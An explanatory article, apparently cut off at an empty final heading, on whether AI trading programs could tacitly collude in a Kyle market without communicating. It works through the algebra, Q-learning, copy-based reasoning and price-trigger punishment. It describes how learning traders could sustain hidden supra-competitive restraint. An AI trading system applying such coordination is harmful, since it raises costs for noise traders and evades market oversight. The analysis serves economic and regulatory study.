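# Whether AI Traders Could Coordinate Without Communicating to Protect One Another's Profits

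## How one trader's orders reduce another's profit

Algorithmic collusion in trading is the possibility that automated trading systems, each working only for its own owner and without agreeing or communicating, settle into a pattern that earns them more than competition would allow. Buy orders push the price up and sell orders push it down, so traders who act on the same information worsen one another's prices, and as a group they earn more when each trades less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) reported in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that fairly simple learning programs came to trade less in this way in a simulated market. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from such simulations, and much less is known about live markets.

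Suppose two investment funds have both worked out that a share now trading at $100 will be worth $110 by the end of the day. Each purchase of 1,000 shares raises the price by $1, and everyone who buys in the same round pays the same final price. If the first fund buys 4,000 shares and the second stays out, the price rises to $104 and the first fund makes $6 a share, or $24,000. If the second fund also buys 3,000 shares in that round, the price rises to $107. The first fund's profit drops to $12,000 and the second fund makes $9,000, so together they make $3,000 less than the first would have made alone.

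The second fund cost the first $3 on each of 4,000 shares, or $12,000, just by buying. That cost does not appear in the second fund's accounts, so a fund that considers only its own profit has no reason to buy less because of it.

### The Kyle market

Most work on the question uses a model that Kyle built in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) to study how prices come to reflect private knowledge. The model has three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows something about an asset's value that the price does not yet reflect. Kyle called this trader an insider, but the knowledge can be legitimate. Dou and colleagues include forecasts that a fund extracts from public data with machine learning. A noise trader places orders that carry no information about value, for example because it needs cash. A market maker is a firm that quotes prices and takes the other side of incoming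 orders.

In each round of trading, the asset's value, v, varies randomly around an average, v̄, that everybody knows. The informed traders learn v and choose their orders, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. At the same time, noise traders place orders that add up to a random amount, u. The market maker sees only the total order flow, y, and cannot tell which part of it came from informed traders. It sets a single price, p, and trades whatever quantity clears the market. Then v becomes public, and an informed trader who ordered x earns a profit of (v − p)x.

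Without noise traders, the market maker could infer v directly from the order flow, and knowing v in advance would bring no profit. Kyle described the noise traders' orders as camouflage for the informed trader, whose profit comes from the noise traders' losses.

Competition among market makers drives their expected profit to zero, which means that the price has to equal the best available estimate of v given the order flow. When v and u both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that estimate is a straight line:

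p = v̄ + λy

The slope λ is the price impact, or how far each unit of total order flow moves the price against the traders whose orders move it. In the example of the two funds, λ was $1 per 1,000 shares. Kyle called 1/λ the depth of the market. A market maker sets λ higher when they fear that the other side knows a lot, and lower when there is plenty of noise trading, because a large order is then more likely to carry no information.

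Kyle's model has a single informed trader, who accounts for its own effect on the price. Since noise orders average out to zero, its expected profit from an order of size x is (v − v̄ − λx)x. This profit is largest when x = (v − v̄)/(2λ), which moves the price, on average, halfway from v̄ to v. A larger order would lower the expected profit because the worse price would apply to every unit.

### Several traders with the same information

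Dou and colleagues have two or more informed traders trade repeatedly in this market, with a new short-lived asset each time. They suggest thinking of these assets as options or futures close to expiry. If there are I informed traders and their orders sum to X, trader i expects to make (v − v̄ − λX) times its own order.

One more unit earns trader i the gap that is still left between price and value, v − v̄ − λX. It also raises the price by λ on every unit that trader i is already buying, at a cost of λ times its own order. The trader should keep buying until the two are equal. If all I traders reason this way and place the same order, X is I times that order, and solving for it gives

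x = (v − v̄)/((I + 1)λ)

This is the Nash outcome, the competitive benchmark, in which no trader can gain by changing its own order alone in a single round.

Now let the same traders act as one and maximise their joint profit, which is the cartel outcome. One more unit still earns the remaining gap, but the group now counts the higher price on all of its members' units, a cost of λX. The total order comes to (v − v̄)/(2λ), exactly what Kyle's lone trader would choose, and each member's share of it is

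x = (v − v̄)/(2Iλ)

The gap between the competitive and cartel benchmarks grows with the number of traders. Under competition, two traders push the price two thirds of the way to v and ten push it ten elevenths of the way, while a cartel of any size stops at half. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a study of learning agents in this market and in a pricing game, Tran and Yu (2026) put the cartel's profit at 9/8 of the Nash profit with two traders and 4/3 with three. By the same algebra, a cartel of ten earns about three times the Nash profit. Most simulations use two traders, the case in which a cartel has the least to gain.

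### Putting a weight on the rival's profit

Traders can also end up somewhere between these benchmarks. To describe such cases, suppose that each trader maximises its own profit plus w times the profits of all its rivals. An extra unit now costs it λ times its own order, as before, and also w times λ times everyone else's orders. Setting this equal to the remaining gap and solving for a common order gives

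x = (v − v̄)/(λ(I + 1 + (I − 1)w))

This is the Nash order when w = 0 and the cartel order when w = 1. A trader internalises a rival's loss by counting some share of it as its own, and w is that share. In the two-fund example, a second fund with w = 0.5 would count $6,000 of the first fund's $12,000 loss as its own.

The idea is much older than the trading literature. *Common ownership, market power, and innovation* (Vives, 2020) calls the weight the "degree of internalization" and traces it to the "coefficient of effective sympathy" of the nineteenth-century economist Edgeworth. Today it is mainly used to study competing companies that share owners. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) showed that such ownership leads firms to take rivals' profits into account in a market where they compete by choosing quantities. The Kyle market has the same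 structure as this quantity competition when λ is held fixed.

Shared owners give a firm's managers a reason to care about a rival's profit, but two trading programs need not have any such reason. For them, w describes behaviour. Any common order between the two benchmarks corresponds to some w, so a researcher can watch two programs trade and work out the weight that would have produced the same orders, even if their code never refers to a rival's profit.

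### The gain from restraint and the temptation to break it

This example uses two traders, with v − v̄ = 1 and λ = 1, to keep the arithmetic simple. All profits below are averages over the noise.

| Outcome | First trader's order | Second trader's order | Price rise | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/9 (0.111) |
| Cartel | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/8 (0.125) |
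| First trader departs from the cartel | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 9/64 (0.141) | 3/32 (0.094) |

Cutting both orders from 1/3 to 1/4 raises each trader's profit by 12.5%. But if the first trader knows that the second has cut its order, it can earn more by ordering 3/8. The second trader's order uses up a quarter of the gap between price and value, and the first trader's most profitable order is half of the remaining 3/4. This earns the first trader 9/64, which is 12.5% more than the cartel profit. The second trader loses twice as much as the first gains, and its profit falls to 3/32, less than if neither had cut its order.

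The second trader's best reply to 3/8 is 5/16, the first trader's best reply to that is 11/32, and if they keep taking turns, their orders converge on 1/3. Two traders who each look one round ahead and respond correctly therefore end at the Nash outcome, wherever they start. Kyle ruled out a related kind of promise in his own model, where the lone trader cannot commit in advance to a particular way of trading. He thought this reasonable because trading is anonymous and informed traders have strong incentives to cheat on any such commitment.

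These figures hold λ fixed, but an attentive market maker would raise it when traders restrain their orders. If traders order less for a given gap between v and v̄, an informed order of any given size implies a larger gap, so the best estimate of v has to respond more strongly to it. Tran and Yu give the totals when the market maker prices correctly in each case. With the typical size of the noise orders and the typical distance of v from v̄ both set to 1, two Nash traders order √2 (about 1.41) in total per unit of v − v̄, and a cartel orders 1. Both λ and joint profit equal √2/3 (about 0.471) for the Nash pair and 0.5 for the cartel. Restraint therefore raises joint profit by about 6%, roughly half the gain with λ fixed. With three traders, the gain falls from 33% to about 15%.

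A market maker who estimates λ from a long record will hardly react to one unusual round, so a trader who departs once from the cartel still makes 12.5% more than by staying in. Re-estimating λ also shifts the cost of the cartel's restraint from the market maker to the noise traders, whose trades become more expensive as λ rises.

Which of the two figures applies depends on how a study builds its market. Tran and Yu hold λ at its Nash value for the agents they build on language models, and re-estimate it for simpler learners. The market maker of Dou and colleagues re-estimates its pricing rule from the last 10,000 rounds, but the cartel's gain in their baseline market stays close to 12.5% because λ barely responds to what the informed traders do. Their market has a fourth group of participants, investors who ignore news, buy when the price falls below its long-run average and sell when it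 rises above it. The market maker also tries to keep its inventory small. When this fourth group is large, as it is in the baseline, its demand determines λ almost by itself. When the group is small, the price approaches Kyle's original rule and 6% is the better estimate.

### The profit index and tacit collusion

To compare results across markets, Dou and colleagues place profits on a scale between the two benchmarks:

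Δ = (average profit − Nash profit)/(cartel profit − Nash profit)

This profit index is 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the cartel outcome. If the two traders in the table each order 0.30, the price rises by 0.60 and each makes 0.12. The index is then 0.64 and the matching weight w is one third. The first cuts in order size below the Nash level bring most of the gain in profit, so the index rises quickly at first.

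The index can be high even when profits are close to the competitive level. At 0.64, each trader makes 0.12, only 8% more than the Nash profit of 0.111, because the Nash and cartel profits are so close with two traders. The index can also be the same for excessive restraint as for moderate restraint. Two traders who order 0.20 each, well below the cartel order, make 0.12 each, the same as if they had ordered 0.30 each. Tran and Yu therefore also report an index based on orders, which is 0.4 when each trader orders 0.30 and 1.6 when each orders 0.20.

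Neither index shows why the traders hold back. Restraint here means trading less aggressively than in the Nash outcome, whatever the cause. Tacit collusion usually has a narrower meaning. It is restraint without agreement that lasts because traders who break it are punished, normally by rivals who trade aggressively for a while and worsen the price. Tran and Yu keep that condition and call an outcome between Nash and the cartel collusive only if somebody enforces it. Dou and colleagues drop it. They require only that traders earn more than the Nash profit and that each could gain in the short run by departing, at the others' expense. Two traders who order 0.30 each would qualify, but economists disagree about whether this should be called collusion when errors in learning keep the orders low.

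### How a trading program learns

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes its situation, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward later. In the kind of trading firm Dou and colleagues have in mind, a research team forecasts what an asset is worth, and the learning program turns the forecast into orders. Its reward is the profit on those orders. The program isn't given the value of λ, the number of its rivals or any concept of a cartel. It has to explore, by trying random orders to find out what they earn, and exploit, by choosing the order that has looked best so far. Dou and colleagues' programs begin by ordering entirely at random, and the share of random orders then falls gradually towards zero.

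Q-learning is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for every order it can place. Each entry, written Q(s, x), is a running estimate of what order x is worth in state s, including the profits expected to follow in later rounds. After each round the program changes a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the order it placed:

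new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × (highest Q in the next state)]

Here π is the profit just made. The forgetting rate α sets how much weight the latest round gets relative to everything before it, and the discount factor ρ sets how much weight future profit gets relative to present profit. Dou and colleagues use α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.95. Suppose an entry is 2.40, the noise traders happen to buy heavily in the same round as the program, and the program loses 0.50. If the best entry in the next state is also 2.40, the bracket is −0.50 + 0.95 × 2.40 = 1.78, and the entry falls to 0.99 × 2.40 + 0.01 × 1.78, or about 2.394. The change is small, but if another order in the same row has an entry of 2.395, the program will now choose that order instead. It will return to the first order only when it experiments or when the other order's estimate falls.

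In simulations by Dou and colleagues, a state consists of the last price, the last value and the current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 possible orders, each program has 46,500 entries to fill in, and it fills in one per round. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until no program had changed its preferred orders for a million rounds, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

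The update rule does not include rivals' profits, so each program's stated goal has w = 0. The term with ρ distinguishes the program from a trader who looks only one round ahead. An order placed today moves today's price, which is part of the state that every program takes as input tomorrow, and the rivals' next orders may depend on it. Through that term, rivals' reactions to a price can affect the estimated value of an order today.

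## From forecasting a rival to holding back

A trading model that forecasts an asset's value may also be able to forecast a rival's order, for example because both firms buy the same data. Take two traders who both know the gap v − v̄, and let E[x₂] be the order that trader 1 expects from trader 2. On each unit, trader 1 expects to make v − v̄ − λx₁ − λE[x₂], so its most profitable order is

x₁ = (v − v̄ − λE[x₂])/(2λ)

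Trader 1 buys 50 fewer shares for every 100 it expects its rival to buy. With v − v̄ = 1 and λ = 1, it orders 1/2 if it expects to trade alone and 1/3 if it expects the rival to order 1/3.

Trader 1 makes this cut only because the rival's buying leaves less profit to take. The formula leaves out the loss that Trader 1's own order causes the rival. If both traders forecast correctly, both order 1/3, which is the Nash outcome, and more accurate forecasts cannot move them closer to the cartel outcome.

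Inaccurate forecasts can lead traders to hold back. If each trader expects the other to order 1/2, each orders 1/4, which is the cartel order. But both expected the price to rise by 3/4, and it rises by only 1/2. A program that learns from such errors will lower its forecast of the rival's order and order more itself, so this restraint should fade unless something prevents the program from correcting its forecast.

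If only one trader can forecast, and the other knows it, the two compete harder. Suppose trader 1 can always predict trader 2's order. Trader 2 then knows that each unit it buys will make trader 1 buy half a unit less, so its purchases move the price only half as far. Its best order rises to 1/2, and trader 1 responds with 1/4. Trader 2 makes 1/8, while trader 1 makes 1/16, little more than half of its Nash profit. Their joint profit falls from 0.222 to 0.188. Economists call this pattern Stackelberg leadership and know it from industries in which one firm sets its output first.

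Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, found a related effect among back-runners, traders who know nothing about an asset's value and try to infer it from informed investors' past orders. The investors respond by randomising their orders, unless the back-runners' information about those orders is too poor to matter. More accurate information about the orders can leave the back-runners worse off and the investors better off.

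A trader can even gain by giving its information away. Goldstein, Xiong and Yang (2023) showed in *Information Sharing in Financial Markets* that a poorly informed investor does best by sharing its information with a well-informed one. The well-informed investor trades against that information, which offsets part of the sharer's price impact and lets the sharer trade more aggressively. The market then becomes less liquid, and the well-informed investor loses by having received the information.

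Traders who forecast one another also have a reason to distort one another's forecasts. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) calculates the value to a player of changing what its opponents infer from its actions. In one example, which is not a trading model, two players push a shared quantity towards opposite targets, and each sees it only through a noisy private signal. Giving both players the combined signal reduced their losses, and the reduction was about ten times as large as when they shared a target. Babichenko attributes the difference to the losses from manipulating each other's beliefs.

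### Similar and different information

So far both traders have known the gap exactly. Suppose instead that each has its own forecast of the gap, f, that the two forecasts are equally good, and that a trader whose forecast is f expects its rival's to be cf on average. The number c is 0 when the forecasts have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Each trader's best order is then

x = f/(λ(2 + c))

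*Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev, 2025) solves a market of this kind, in which two traders observe the same value with independent errors. The solution reduces to the formula above when the traders know λ.

Each trader orders half of its forecast gap when c = 0, as a lone trader would, and a third when c = 1. Average profit is proportional to 1/(2 + c)², so it falls by more than half as the forecasts go from unrelated to identical. The traders could recover some of this loss, without sharing their forecasts, if both switched to the order size that maximises their joint profit. This would not raise profit at c = 0, but would raise it by 4% at c = 0.5 and 12.5% at c = 1. Traders whose models make similar forecasts therefore have the most to gain from holding back, though neither has a reason to cut its orders first.

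These figures are for a single round. When private information stays valuable for several rounds, traders also have to decide how quickly to use it. Kyle's lone trader spreads its orders out, so the price absorbs the information gradually. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, gave the same information to several traders and found that they compete so aggressively that prices reveal most of it very rapidly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, prices reveal all of it immediately.

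A simple case without noise shows why. λ stays at 1, and the traders use their information over two rounds, with the price rise from the first carrying over to the second. A lone trader orders 1/3 in each round. Two competing traders together order about 0.61 in the first round, because each can take any profit the other leaves for later. Their combined profit is 0.27, while a cartel that trades like the lone trader makes 0.33. The cartel therefore earns about 22% more than the competing traders, compared with 12.5% more when there is only one round.

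Different information can have the opposite effect. In Foster and Viswanathan (1996), *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, each trader starts with its own noisy estimate of the asset's value and learns about the others' estimates from the order flow. This threatens to become an endless problem. Trader 1 wants to infer trader 2's signal from past trading, but trader 2's orders depended on what it believed about trader 1's signal, and so on. It turns out that the market maker's running estimates summarise everything useful in the past, so each trader can follow a simple rule:

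order = β × (own signal − the market's current estimate of that signal)

Here β is a number that changes from round to round. Foster and Viswanathan did not prove that an equilibrium of this form always exists. Choi and Larsen (2026) proved this thirty years later in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*. They also give the best order for a trader that has departed from the rule. The departure leaves its rivals with a mistaken estimate, and the trader adds a term to its order to exploit the mistake.

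Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, explains why such traders sometimes wait. Informed traders learn faster from the order flow than the market maker does, so a large order reveals more to a trader's competitors than to the market maker. Each trader would therefore prefer that a competitor trade first.

Waiting becomes more likely as the day goes on. Suppose the asset's value is the sum of two traders' signals, and trading has brought the market's estimate of that sum close to 10, or 5 for each signal. A trader whose signal is 7 now has reason to think its rival's is near 3. Under the rule above, the trader with 7 buys and the trader with 3 sells. The same two traders can therefore race in the morning, while much of their information overlaps, and become cautious by the afternoon, when the information that is still private leads them to trade in opposite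 directions.

Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, found that this caution can outweigh the early race. In their continuous-trading version of the model, there is always a date after which prices are less informative than they would be with a single informed trader. So much private information is left near the end that the market becomes almost completely illiquid. Foster and Viswanathan (1994), in *Strategic Trading with Asymmetrically Informed Traders and Long-Lived Information*, studied a case in which one trader knows everything the other knows and something more. The less informed trader can infer the extra information from the order flow more precisely than the market maker can. According to Vives, the better-informed trader tries to limit this learning and, on rare occasions, trades against its own information.

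None of these traders cares about a rival's profit. A trader that waits is protecting its own information, so slow trading alone does not show that w is above 0.

Acting as one is also not always more profitable than competing. Banerjee and colleagues consider a market maker who knows whether noise trading is heavy or light, while the informed traders know only the odds. Without this uncertainty, by the formulas in the example they plot, two traders who pool their signals and trade as one earn about 4% more than two competitors. But the colluding pair responds more sharply to the risk of a high λ. As the uncertainty grows, the pair cuts its orders until it earns less than the two competitors combined, and eventually less than even one of them. Banerjee and colleagues warn that learning programs face this kind of uncertainty too, so high profits in a simulation do not necessarily mean that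 the programs are colluding.

### Traders that run the same model

Two funds may use the same model, or models trained on similar data. Supervisors worry that such models will herd, buying or selling at the same time. But similarity might also lead to restraint. When trader 1 evaluates a slightly larger order, it may predict that a similar program facing the same gap will also order slightly more.

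Let r be the number of extra units that trader 1 expects from its rival for each unit it adds to its own order. One more unit then goes with a price rise of λ(1 + r) instead of λ. With v − v̄ = 1 and λ = 1, and both traders ordering x, the unit earns the remaining gap, 1 − 2x, and costs (1 + r)x through the worse price on trader 1's existing order. Setting the two equal gives

x = 1/(3 + r)

A trader that put a weight of w = r on its rival's profit would place the same order, but for a different reason. A trader with r = 0.5 cares only about its own profit, but expects that when its own order is larger, its rival's will be too.

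| r | Order of each trader | Price rise | Profit of each trader | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.323 | 0.645 | 0.114 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.308 | 0.615 | 0.118 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.122 | 0.82 |
| 1 (cartel) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 1 |

At r = 0.5, the pair gets about 82% of the cartel's extra profit, even though each trader cuts its orders by only about 57% as much as it would in a cartel.

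A trader who overestimates r loses profit. Suppose trader 1 acts on r = 0.5, but trader 2 runs a different program and plays its best response. Their orders settle at 1/4 and 3/8, respectively, the same as when one trader departs from a cartel, and trader 1 makes about 16% less than at the Nash outcome.

r is hard to estimate from past trading. Two traders at the Nash outcome each order a third of the gap in every round, so their orders move one for one. A program that estimated r by comparing its orders with its rival's would get 1 and cut its order to 1/4 of the gap. But the orders moved together only because v changed. If trader 1 ordered more while v stayed the same, trader 2's order in that round would not change. Similar forecasts (a high c) therefore do not imply similar choices about how much of a given gap to trade (a high r), and only r gives a trader a reason to order less than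 at the Nash outcome.

Other traders in the market can wipe out the gain. Suppose two copies coordinate perfectly, with r = 1 between them, and a third trader has nothing in common with them. With λ = 1 and a gap of 1, three competing traders make 1/16, or 0.0625, each. If the copies cut their orders and the third trader does not react, the copies make about 0.070 each. But the third trader will want to buy more once the copies buy less. Once all three have adjusted their orders, the copies act like a single trader facing one rival and share a profit of 1/9, or about 0.056 each, which is less than they would make by competing with each other. The third trader's profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9.

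Salant, Switzer and Reynolds described the same problem for merging companies in 1983. By this algebra, at least nine of ten traders would have to be copies for holding back to raise their profits. All of this assumes that λ stays fixed.

### Whether a copy's choice is a reason to hold back

The argument for acting on r is older than trading algorithms. If the two traders can order only 1/4 (cooperating) or 1/3 (defecting), their market is a prisoner's dilemma. Each trader does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither defects than if both defect.

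| Trader 1's order | Trader 1's profit if trader 2 orders 1/4 | Trader 1's profit if trader 2 orders 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| 1/3 | 0.139 | 0.111 |

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that perfectly rational players should cooperate in this game. If both are rational and face the same problem, they will reach the same answer, so they need only compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. He called this reasoning superrationality. When he tried the game on twenty friends by letter, however, fourteen defected.

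Hofstadter's argument needs players who reason in exactly the same way. Evidential decision theory also applies to players who reason only similarly. It tells a person to choose the option they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, given everything the choice is evidence for. If ordering 1/4 is evidence that a similar program has also ordered 1/4, that counts in favour of ordering 1/4, even if neither order affects the other. In the trading example, r measures the strength of this evidence.

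Causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it causes. The copy submits its order at the same time as trader 1 and cannot see trader 1's order, so trader 1's choice cannot affect it. Whatever the copy has ordered, trader 1 makes more by ordering 1/3, as both columns of the table show. The philosopher David Lewis defended this theory. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he compared the prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a visible thousand dollars on the table. The other player's choice corresponds to the prediction. Lewis pointed out that the two theories disagree even if that choice matches yours only slightly more often than chance. He would have taken the thousand dollars, and so would also have defected in the prisoner's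 dilemma.

Defenders of evidential reasoning point out that two copies that reason their way to 1/4 make 0.125 each, while two that follow the causal argument make 0.111 each. Causal theorists answer that the evidential trader was lucky in its partner and could have made 0.139 given that partner.

Even someone who accepts evidential reasoning can doubt the value of r. If trader 1 knows its own program and forecast, it can work out what a copy will order. It then learns nothing new about the copy from its own choice, so r is 0. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed an objection of this type in the 1980s. The objection is weaker when a program cannot predict the result of its own deliberation, which may often be true of a large model.

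### What each program would need to know

*Program equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a way to make the copy's order depend on trader 1's choice of program, a dependence that even a causal theorist would accept. Each player submits a computer program that receives the other player's program as its input. In the trading example, a program could order 1/4 if the other program is identical to it and 1/3 otherwise. A trader whose rival has submitted this program can make 0.125 by submitting the same one, but at most 0.111 by submitting any other, because the rival's program then orders 1/3. Submitting the same program is therefore the best response for a purely selfish trader.

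The rule fails if the two programs differ by a single character, even one that has no effect on what they do. Later researchers built versions that tolerate such differences. Caspar Oesterheld, for example, proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. The chance of unconditional cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Each side still has to see the other's program and be sure that the program it sees is the one that will trade.

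Oesterheld and colleagues weakened the first of these requirements in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). Their players see only a single number measuring how different they are from each other, and can cooperate when it is low enough. The researchers proved that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's programs, and showed in experiments that simple machine-learning methods can learn to cooperate this way.

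Traders in an ordinary securities market have neither the program nor the number. Trading firms guard their code, and rivals learn nothing about a model from an anonymous order it places. If two firms showed each other their programs in order to trade less, they would be communicating. More likely, firms would learn from a shared supplier's publicity that many of them use the same model. Each would then have some reason to expect similar behaviour, but a program still could not check whether a particular rival had modified the model or given it different instructions.

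### Training copies together

A program can also hold back without reasoning about copies, because of how its developer trained or selected it. The model's prediction for this case is clear, though what follows is inferred from its algebra and is not an experimental result.

Suppose a developer trains a program by having it trade against a copy of itself, and both currently order x. In the most common approach, each copy tries slightly larger and smaller orders at random and shifts towards those that earned more. The two copies experiment independently, so on average the rival's order stays at x while one copy tries something different. With λ = 1 and a gap of 1, a copy's own profit then changes at the rate

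1 − 3x

per unit added to its order. This is positive below 1/3 and negative above it, so training pushes the program towards the Nash outcome. The learner treats its copy as part of a fixed environment, even though the copy is about to receive the same update.

Now suppose the developer makes many versions of the program, lets each trade only against copies of itself, and keeps the version with the highest profit. Both orders change together from one version to the next, so the profit of each copy changes at the rate

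1 − 4x

This reaches zero at 1/4, and selection favours the cartel outcome. At x = 0.3, independent experimentation raises the order, while selection among pairs of copies lowers it.

Intermediate cases arise when the copies' random experiments are correlated, for instance because both draw on the same random numbers. A copy that tries a larger order then tends to meet a larger order from its rival. If the correlation between equally large experiments is r, profit changes at the rate 1 − (3 + r)x, and training settles at x = 1/(3 + r). A technical detail of the training set-up can thus have the same effect as a belief about similar rivals.

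The closest experiments only partly fit the prediction for independent learners. Tran and Yu trained copies of small language models against each other. In a pricing game, the models ended near the Nash outcome. One of their trading models held back because it had learned a fixed rule that ignored its rival.

Most ordinary ways of choosing a trading program also favour the Nash outcome. A fund treats everyone else's orders as given when it tests a new program on recorded prices, or when it gives the program a small account in a live market and looks at that account's profit. If all the existing programs order 1/4, either test would favour a newcomer that orders 3/8. Selection for joint performance would need somebody who benefits from the profits of all the copies, such as a supplier who tunes one model to raise its clients' average return.

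Dou and colleagues' programs share a learning method, but each learns only from its own profit. By the argument above, similarity alone should lead them to the Nash outcome, so something else must have caused their restraint.

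## Restraint enforced through prices

The programs that Dou and colleagues simulated trade in the same market over many rounds, so a large order in one round can lead a rival to place larger orders in later rounds. If that reaction would reduce a program's profits enough, the program earns more by keeping its own orders small. In an anonymous market, the rival can detect a large order only through the price, because no other sign of the order is public.

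### Punishment when orders are visible

Suppose first that the two traders from the earlier example can see each other's orders after every round. As before, λ = 1 and the gap between v and v̄ is 1. Each trader orders 1/4 in every round, but if either ever orders a different amount, both order 1/3 in every later round.

A trader who follows the rule makes 1/8 per round. A trader who breaks it by ordering 3/8 makes 9/64 once and 1/9 in each later round. Breaking the rule therefore gains 1/64 now and loses 1/72 in every round after that. With a discount factor of ρ, the later losses are worth 1/72 × ρ/(1 − ρ) today, so breaking the rule does not pay if

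ρ/(72(1 − ρ)) ≥ 1/64

This holds when ρ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Dou and colleagues use 0.95, at which permanent punishment costs the trader about 17 times what it gained. Even two rounds of punishment would deter it.

The threat is credible because 1/3 is the best reply to 1/3, so neither trader would gain by skipping the punishment. Game theorists call such a plan a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by departing from it at any point, even after another trader has. Ordering 1/3 in every round from the start is also a subgame perfect equilibrium. Patience therefore makes restraint possible, but traders who cannot talk still have to arrive at the same rule.

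The required patience rises with the number of traders. By the same algebra, the smallest sufficient ρ for I traders is

(I + 1)²/(I² + 6I + 1)

which is 0.57 for three traders and 0.75 for ten. Partial restraint needs less patience, because the temptation shrinks faster than the benefit. Two traders who each order 7/24, halfway between the cartel order and the Nash order, need a ρ of only 3/11, or about 0.27.

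### Punishment when only the price is visible

Traders in the Kyle market learn the price and, after the round, the value. If there were no noise traders, each trader could work out the total order from the price and subtract its own to find its rival's exact order. But because noise traders also trade, a price rise of 0.60 where restraint should have produced 0.50 might mean that the rival cheated, or only that noise traders happened to buy.

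Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), for firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price. Their firms follow a price-trigger strategy. They limit output while prices look normal, and return to competitive output for a time after a suspicious price. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm knows that a suspicious price is the result of bad luck. The firms punish anyway, because otherwise a firm would lose nothing by cheating. Price wars therefore reduce profits from time to time even while the collusion holds.

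For the two traders, a suspicious price is one that has moved too far towards v. Suppose the noise orders have a standard deviation σu of 0.1, and both traders switch to Nash orders for good once the price is more than one standard deviation above what restraint would produce. Noise alone triggers the switch in 16% of rounds. Let a be this chance of a false alarm, and let π be each trader's profit when both order x. Restraint is then worth

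D = (π − 1/9)/(1 − ρ + ρa)

more to each trader than competing from the start. A slightly larger order earns 1 − 3x per extra unit now, but it also raises the chance of losing D. If that chance rises by f per unit, each trader holds back as long as

ρfD ≥ 1 − 3x

In this example f is about 2.4. With ρ = 0.95, the left side at the cartel order of 0.25 is 0.16 and the right side is 0.25, so the traders cannot sustain the cartel outcome. At an order of 0.30 the left side is just over 0.10 and the right side is 0.10, so they can sustain partial restraint. But a false alarm ends it after about six rounds on average, which cuts its value to a quarter of what it would be if the traders could see each other's orders. A shorter punishment would waste less profit but also deter less.

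Repeating the calculation for other thresholds shows that none supports any restraint once σu is above about 0.13, because the noise then makes a trader's extra order too hard to detect.

### Why a Kyle market is hard to police

Dou and colleagues wanted a market in which noise and price impact could vary separately, so they added the investors who ignore news. These investors place a total order of

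z = −ξ(p − v̄)

where ξ reflects the size of the group. The market maker sees the order flow y from informed and noise traders, knows how the added investors will respond to each price, and takes the other side of whatever is left over. It chooses the price that minimises the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

The first term is the cost of holding inventory, and the second is the cost of setting a price far from the true value. Dou and colleagues fix θ, the weight on pricing errors, at 0.1. The resulting price is

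p = v̄ + [ξy + θ(E[v|y] − v̄)]/(ξ² + θ)

where E[v|y] is the best estimate of v given the order flow. If ξ is very large, λ is close to 1/ξ. If ξ is close to zero, the price is simply E[v|y], as in Kyle's model.

In the theoretical part of the paper, rational traders follow a price-trigger strategy. When v is above average, they treat a price as suspicious if it is more than ω standard deviations of the noise above the level expected under restraint. When v is below average, they treat a price as suspicious if it is more than ω standard deviations below that level. After a suspicious price, the traders switch to Nash orders in the next round with probability η, and the punishment can last for up to T rounds.

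Dou and colleagues then prove that such a strategy cannot support restraint when σu is large, for the reason in the example above. They prove that it also fails when ξ is small relative to θ, however little noise there is.

This second result is surprising, but it follows from how prices are set in Kyle's market. When there is less noise trading, the market maker raises λ and the informed traders cut their orders in proportion, so cheating is no easier to spot. By Tran and Yu's totals for this market, if v is one standard deviation from its average, two traders in a cartel each order 0.5σu. A trader who cheats orders 0.75σu, which shifts the order flow by a quarter of a standard deviation of the noise, whether σu is large or small. With the threshold at one standard deviation, cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from 16% to 23%.

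In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues described this as a conflict between policing and profit. The traders can police one another only if prices reveal what they did, but they also need a low price impact to profit, and in Kyle's market the impact stays low only if their orders remain hidden among the noise.

A large group of investors who ignore news removes the conflict. At ξ = 500, λ is about 0.002 and hardly depends on what the informed traders do. With a gap of 1, each member of a cartel orders 125 units and a cheater orders 187.5. If σu is 0.1, the extra 62.5 units equal 625 standard deviations of the noise, so the cheating would be obvious.

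### Two programs in a quiet market

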